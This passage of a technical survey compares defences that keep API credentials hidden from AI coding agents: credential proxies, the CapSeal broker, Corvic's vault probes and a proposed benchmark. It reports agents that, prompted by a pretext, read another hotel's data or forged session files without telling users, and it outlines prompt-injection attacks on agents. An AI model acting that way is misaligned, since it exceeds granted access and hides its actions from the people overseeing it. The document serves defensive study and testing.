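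nono's proxy can also avoid the certificate problem. In one mode, a program sends plain HTTP to an address on the laptop that includes the name of the service, and the proxy forwards the request over HTTPS. The readable part of the journey never leaves the machine, so the sandbox doesn't need to trust a new authority. This works only for programs that let the developer change the service's address. For the rest, later versions of nono decrypt the connection with an authority created for that session.

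Whatever the operator allows, the proxy blocks the cloud metadata addresses. It also always connects to the exact network address it checked, so a host name can't resolve to a harmless address during the check and to the metadata service afterwards.

The proxy runs unsandboxed in what nono's documentation calls the supervisor process. That process starts the agent, holds the agent's API keys and handles requests from code the agent controls. It would be a poor place to also keep the laptop's polling token, because a bug in the proxy could expose everything in that process.

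### Credentials for one tool and one kind of request

By default, any program in a Docker sandbox can use the credentials that the proxy inserts. nolabs' *nono* describes a way to narrow this access, in which a broker outside the agent's control runs chosen tools in their own sandboxes. When the agent calls GitHub's command-line tool, the broker starts it with separate file access, network rules and credentials, so a script that the agent writes doesn't get the tool's GitHub credential.

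The project's example also limits what the tool may do. The broker checks the command's arguments and lets the agent run only the commands that list and view issues. The proxy then checks the request's method and path, and accepts only read requests for a single repository's issues. If a planted instruction gets the agent to ask for a new pull request, the broker should refuse the command, and the proxy would refuse the request even if the command ran.

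NVIDIA's proxy checks which executable opened a connection, as well as the host and port. A rule that allows a single-purpose tool is quite restrictive, but one that allows the Python interpreter gives access to any script the agent can write. NVIDIA therefore recommends naming the specific executable that needs each destination.

### LangSmith's callback

LangSmith is LangChain's commercial platform for building and running agents. Its sandboxes use a proxy whose rules can match a path as well as a host. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) gives an example in which the proxy adds a GitHub token only to requests for repositories or the user's profile. LangChain controls the sandbox's network, so a program can't avoid the proxy by ignoring the environment variable that normally sets a program's proxy.

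When one service runs agents for many people, each with their own permissions, a fixed secret isn't enough. The operator can instead set up a *callback*, an address that the proxy contacts when it has no cached credential for a host. The operator's server returns the headers to insert, and the proxy caches them for a set time. If the server fails or returns a malformed response, the proxy rejects the agent's request rather than sending it without a credential.

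This suits a supervisor well because the server behind the callback can hold a GitHub App's private key and return a one-hour token for one repository, and neither the key nor the token enters the sandbox. Returning the supervisor's own token instead would recreate the shared authority of the developer's GitHub login. As Loganathan describes it, the request to the callback contains the host and port but not the operation, so the server can't issue a read-only token for one call and a write token for the next.

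| | Docker Sandboxes 0.55.0 | nono | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Destination** | Domains that the kit declares and the developer approved | The host configured for the credential | The host in a rule |
| **Session** | One sandbox, if the developer stores the secret that way | A random token for each session | A callback can supply a token for one user |
| **Program** | Any program in the sandbox | One tool, if the operator gives it a separate sandbox | Any program in the sandbox |
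| **Operation** | Network rules can match paths, separately from the binding | Method, path and command arguments | Path |

Limits on the operation are the most useful of these against a compromised agent, but the hardest to write. A path rule works when each operation has its own address. GitHub also offers a GraphQL interface, where every request goes to the same address and the operation is in the body, so a path rule can only allow or block the whole interface. Even with separate addresses, a URL filter can be inadequate, as it was in the Airut project. Where the proxy can't distinguish between operations, the operator has to rely on the token's own permissions.

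## CapSeal and Corvic: two tests of keeping secrets out of the agent

A proxy that checks only the host or path of a request still lets a compromised agent do many things its task doesn't need. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) describes a prototype that hides the secret and also limits the operations an agent can perform with it, and compares this prototype with agents that hold their own keys. In September, five researchers at Corvic AI tested their company's credential vault. Both teams found that the secrets stayed hidden everywhere they checked, but they learned little about the harm an agent can do without seeing the secrets.

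### Typed operations and session-bound handles

CapSeal's trusted component is a *broker*, a program that runs on the same machine as the agent and stores the secrets. The broker makes HTTP requests for the agent and runs commands on a remote server over SSH. Both are *typed operations*, meaning that they have defined fields, which the broker checks against stated limits.

To use a permission, the agent presents a *handle*, an identifier that works only in the session and on the connection for which the broker issued it. A stolen handle is therefore much less useful than a stolen API key. Jin and colleagues assume that an attacker can control everything the agent requests, but doesn't control the broker or have root access to the machine.

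Their main example is a call to a chat service that resembles OpenAI's:

1. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is on the other end of the local socket, so the agent can't pose as another program.
2. The agent asks for a permission. It names the secret, OPENAI_API_KEY, without knowing its value, and proposes limits: POST requests only, to one host and one path, with a body that fits a named template.
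3. A policy engine grants the permission, refuses it or demands further approval. If it grants the permission, the agent receives a handle.
4. The agent sends the handle and the body of its request, along with a sequence number, a random value for one-time use and the time. The broker checks that the session is active, that the handle is still valid and within its quota, and that the message isn't a repeat.
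5. The broker compares the method, host and path with the limits, then checks the size and headers. It rejects a request that already carries an authorisation header. If the body doesn't fit the template, the broker refuses before it uses the key.
6. The broker adds the key, sends the request, and removes any credential it recognises from the reply. It also records the call in a log that reveals later changes.

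The agent receives only the service's cleaned reply or a refusal. The header check in step 5 would also stop the trick used in the Cowork incident, if the attacker's key was in a header the broker examines.

Step 2 is the weak point because the agent proposes its own limits. A compromised agent can ask for very broad limits, so the policy has to refuse them. The experiments used fixed limits and didn't test how well a policy refuses broad ones.

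### The difference from a key-inserting proxy

A simple credential proxy, such as Docker's or the one in ZenML's tutorial, adds the key to any request to an approved host unless the operator sets further rules. The handle from the example instead lets an agent use the key only for chat requests of one shape.

A body template could also help with GitHub's GraphQL interface, where path rules fail. The template would have to list the permitted queries word for word. Somebody has to write and maintain these templates, and an agent that needs an unlisted operation can't proceed.

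CapSeal is even stricter with SSH. Docker lets a sandbox request signatures from an SSH agent on the host, whereas CapSeal's broker runs the remote command itself. It checks the server, the user name, the beginning of the command and the number of arguments, and compares the server's key with a stored one. Jin and colleagues concede that workflows built on SSH agent forwarding would need changes. These workflows presumably include pushing code with Git over SSH.

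A typed operation can still leave the agent too much choice. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for reading hotel reservations. Each agent was working on one hotel, but its user had access to three. In one version, the agent named the hotel and the server correctly checked the user's access to it. When a prompt gave a plausible business reason to read another hotel's data, agents tried to do so in 26 of 41 trials, and the server allowed every attempt.

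Baig and colleagues then removed the hotel field, so that the session determined the hotel. In 56 trials with the same pretext, the tool never accepted a request for another hotel. In 12 of them, however, the agent used its shell to forge the session file that set the hotel. The operator therefore has to remove choices that the task doesn't require and keep the remaining limits where the agent can't write, as CapSeal does by keeping them in the broker.

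### CapSeal's results

Jin and colleagues ran three scenarios for each protocol: a legitimate request, a prompt to reveal the secret, and an attempt to use it outside its limits. They ran every scenario from scripts with fixed prompts. The comparison systems, B1 and B2, both gave the agent direct access to its secrets. Jin and colleagues don't explain how the two differ.

| Outcome | B1 | B2 | CapSeal |
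|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use succeeded, HTTP and SSH | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate request completed, HTTP and SSH | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but its confidence intervals imply about 100 for each system in each scenario. If an event never occurs in n trials, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84). The reported upper end for unauthorised use is 0.037, which gives an n of almost exactly 100.

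Only the first row shows a difference between the systems. The difference is large, but it follows almost directly from the design, since B1 and B2 had a key to reveal and CapSeal's agent didn't. No attack succeeded against any system in the SSH leak and unauthorised-use tests, so those tests can't show that CapSeal prevented one. The attacks may have been too weak, or the test servers may have refused them anyway.

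The completion rate is also weak evidence about coding work, because the legitimate tasks were one authorised web request and one read-only remote command. A strict template is more likely to interfere with a repair that takes dozens of steps.

The delay was small. Jin and colleagues timed 500 calls for each system and protocol, and included simplified reconstructions of two other defences, CaMeL and ClawKeeper:

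| System | HTTP, median | SSH, median | SSH, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 0.160 ms | 7.470 ms | 9.954 ms |
| CapSeal | 0.309 ms | 7.678 ms | 10.500 ms |
| CaMeL-style | 0.392 ms | 7.795 ms | 9.871 ms |
| ClawKeeper-style | 0.896 ms | 8.421 ms | 10.442 ms |

CapSeal nearly doubled the median HTTP time but added only 0.149 ms, which is negligible next to a model's response time. It had the lowest median of the three defences for both HTTP and SSH, although its slowest SSH calls took slightly longer than the others'. The tests used local servers and an SSH connection that was already open, and the timings excluded model calls and any wait for a person's approval. The paper reports no attack results for replayed messages, revoked handles or altered logs, although the design is supposed to handle all three.

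### Corvic's threat analysis

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* divides a credential leak into five stages. The credential first enters a prompt, file or tool setting. It is then copied into conversation history, logs, memory and generated code. Next, a planted instruction or an ordinary error triggers its disclosure or misuse. The agent then acts with the credential's permissions. Finally, the credential keeps working outside the original session.

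A vault can eliminate the first two stages but doesn't by itself deal with the last two. The researchers scored the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to another host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found at run time | 20 | 4 |
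| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

These are the researchers' own judgments about their company's product, not measurements. The high remaining score for excessive permissions is a useful admission.

### Sixteen probes in Corvic's own tenant

Corvic Security Vault stores each outside service as a *connector*, a record of the service's address, the secret and the header that carries the secret. The agent's code gets only the connector's identifier. When the code sends a request to the connector's host, a trusted component adds the secret. This design is closer to a key-inserting proxy than to CapSeal's typed operations.

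The researchers tested one configuration in their own *tenant*, their separate area of the shared service, using connectors set up for that tenant. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, the first with a connector to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second with a connector to GitHub. For each experiment, they ran a fixed set of probes from inside the sandbox, after deciding what result to expect from each probe.

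Five of the 16 scored probes tested whether the vault tied the credential to its host, and one tested whether an authorised call worked. There were two each for environment variables, the file system, disclosure to other services, visibility to the calling code, and cloud metadata. All 16 gave the expected result:

- The sandbox had 20 environment variables. None had a suspicious name or contained a recognisable token, and a search of the 634-byte environment file in /proc found nothing either.
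- None of 12 common credential files existed, and a search for mounted secrets found none.
- Requests to the AWS and Google metadata addresses timed out after six seconds.
- An authenticated request to GitHub for the user's profile succeeded, although the calling code had no token and supplied no authorisation header.
- Three public echo services, which return the headers they receive, showed no credential.
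- A request for OpenAI's list of models failed for lack of authentication in both experiments, so the vault hadn't attached the GitHub credential to it.

The FRED connector didn't work. The vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the request URL and returned an error. The researchers reported this failure separately from the 16 security probes, because no credential had leaked.

The failure weakens the first experiment. No call succeeded, so the experiment never showed the vault inserting a usable FRED key, and the key's absence elsewhere is less informative. The search for leaks also relied partly on the prefixes of common token formats, which FRED keys lack because they are plain strings of letters and digits. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because its connector worked and GitHub's tokens have recognisable prefixes. Searching for the exact value of a dummy credential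 would be more reliable in both experiments.

The study had no comparison system, no repeated trials and no timings. It used fixed probes instead of attacking a model. The only evidence on task completion is the single GitHub request that worked and the FRED request that didn't. The researchers call the study small and purposive. They didn't test redirects, the capture of renewed OAuth tokens or a configured service that turns hostile.

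### Hidden secrets and remaining harm

Together, the two studies support only the conclusion that an agent behind a broker or vault couldn't obtain the secret by the routes tested. This is evidence that brokers and vaults help prevent credential theft, but neither study shows that a compromised agent does less damage during its run.

Corvic's researchers could have tested this with their working GitHub connector, but their probe only read a profile. They didn't try any action that the token allowed but a task didn't need. GitHub couldn't have checked whether a task needed an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a service that receives a valid API key can't distinguish a call from the intended agent from one caused by planted text.

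*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) provides better evidence that hiding data and limiting actions are separate protections. In this system, the agent gets a reference and a short summary instead of the sensitive data, and an executor outside the agent carries out only requests that a policy has approved. Ma and Schmid removed one protection at a time on 24 attacked tasks. Without the references, sensitive data leaked through messages between agents in 5 tasks and through shared memory in 2. Without the executor's check, nothing leaked by either route. In a separate test, the executor refused all 25 hostile requests and accepted 4 valid ones.

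Even the complete system allowed 4 of 629 attacks on a standard benchmark. In all four, the agent did something the policy permitted but the user hadn't wanted, such as acting on the wrong object. Success on the benchmark's ordinary tasks fell from 70% to 61%. Ma and Schmid ran their main tests with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model.

A service can also return a secret that it was allowed to receive. Varlock's *Credential proxy* describes a proxy that removes secrets from replies, but warns that this is an extra precaution and not a boundary. CapSeal also cleans replies, but Jin and colleagues report no scenario in which the service sends the key back. Corvic's echo services weren't allowed to receive the credential, so the tests with them checked whether the vault chose the right destination. Neither study tested an approved host that echoes the secret.

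Neither team looked for flaws in the trusted component. Docker Sandboxes would probably have passed probes like Corvic's during the weeks when its proxy could send keys to the wrong server. That flaw appeared only when a kit changed, so a test with a fixed configuration couldn't find it.

CapSeal's broker issues permissions, uses the secrets and records what happened, so one serious bug could defeat all three functions. *CB4A* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, instead requires the component that approves a request to never handle credentials. CapSeal can partly separate these roles by consulting an outside policy engine.

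The program that holds a key can also be compromised, in which case hiding the key from the agent helps little. Jin and colleagues mention a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that Anthropic lists among the programs that can insert credentials for an agent.

### A comparison of four arrangements

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) notes that few studies compare security mechanisms across coding agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) is a useful precedent. It tested agents on the same five repair tasks under four sets of permissions, for 300 runs in all. With no added restrictions, planted instructions succeeded in 47 of 75 runs. With separate permissions for each agent, they succeeded in 3. Repairs fell only from 72 to 68, but the mean time rose from 145 to 316 seconds. The tradeoff was visible because the study scored attacks and repairs separately.

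A similar test for credentials could use the laptop example, with dummy data and a test organisation of 30 repositories. The agent has to repair a failing test and open a pull request under each of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the sandbox holds | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token | The supervisor's token, valid for all 30 repositories | Nothing (the starting point) |
| Separate narrow token | A one-hour token for one repository | Narrower scope |
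| Credential proxy | A placeholder for the same narrow token | The agent can't copy the token |
| Staged writes | A placeholder for read access only | A separate writer checks each proposed change |

Each arrangement keeps the protections of the one before it, so the testers can attribute any improvement to the protection it adds. If the proxy used a broad token, the test would mix the effects of hiding a token and changing its scope.

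The testers would give every arrangement the same four attacks, in which the agent tries to:

1. send its credential to a server that the testers run;
2. change another repository;
3. delete a branch in the repository it is repairing;
4. put a false statement in the pull request's description.

They would first use a scripted agent that always attempts the attack, so that the results don't depend on whether a model resists. They would then plant the same goals in material that several current models read, to measure how often a real agent attempts them. Every attack the shared token permits should succeed at least once with that token. Otherwise, a low score elsewhere would be as uninformative as CapSeal's zeros for unauthorised use.

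The test also needs runs without an attack, because an agent that refuses everything will never leak a password. *CredLeakBench* (2026) therefore includes genuine requests alongside phishing pages.

The three scores need different evidence:

- For leakage, each run gets a unique token. The testers search for its exact value and common encodings in the agent's output, transcripts and outgoing data, then check whether any copy works from another machine.
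- For unauthorised actions, they examine GitHub's records and the final state of all 30 repositories. Actions by the agent and later use of a stolen token count separately.
- For task completion, they run their own copy of the tests, which the agent can't change, and check that the pull request exists. They also record the time taken and every request for human help.

The testers can't rely on the agent's own account for any of these scores. In the hotel experiment, none of the 12 agents that forged their session files told the user. GitHub's records can also mislead when the two programs share a token, so the testers would have to compare those records with the supervisor's list of requests.

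With 10 tasks and 10 repetitions, each model would make 100 runs for each attack in each arrangement. Four attacks in four arrangements would take 1,600 runs, and another 400 runs without an attack would make 2,000. At the speeds Bouras and colleagues measured, that is about 80 to 175 hours of machine time per model, which the testers could spread over many machines. A result of zero in 100 runs would still leave an upper limit of about 4% on the true rate, and somewhat more in practice because runs of the same task resemble one another.

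The narrow token should stop changes to other repositories, and the proxy should stop the credential from leaking. Probably neither would stop the agent from deleting a branch if its token allows that. Staged writes should stop the deletion, as long as the writer doesn't accept delete operations. A false description might get through all four arrangements. Staged writes are the most likely to block legitimate repairs, because the writer may reject changes that its rules don't cover.

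The trusted components need separate tests, with a stand-in for GitHub that can return a credential in its reply or redirect a request to another host. The testers should also change a destination after the operator approves it and check that the component withholds the key until someone approves the new destination.
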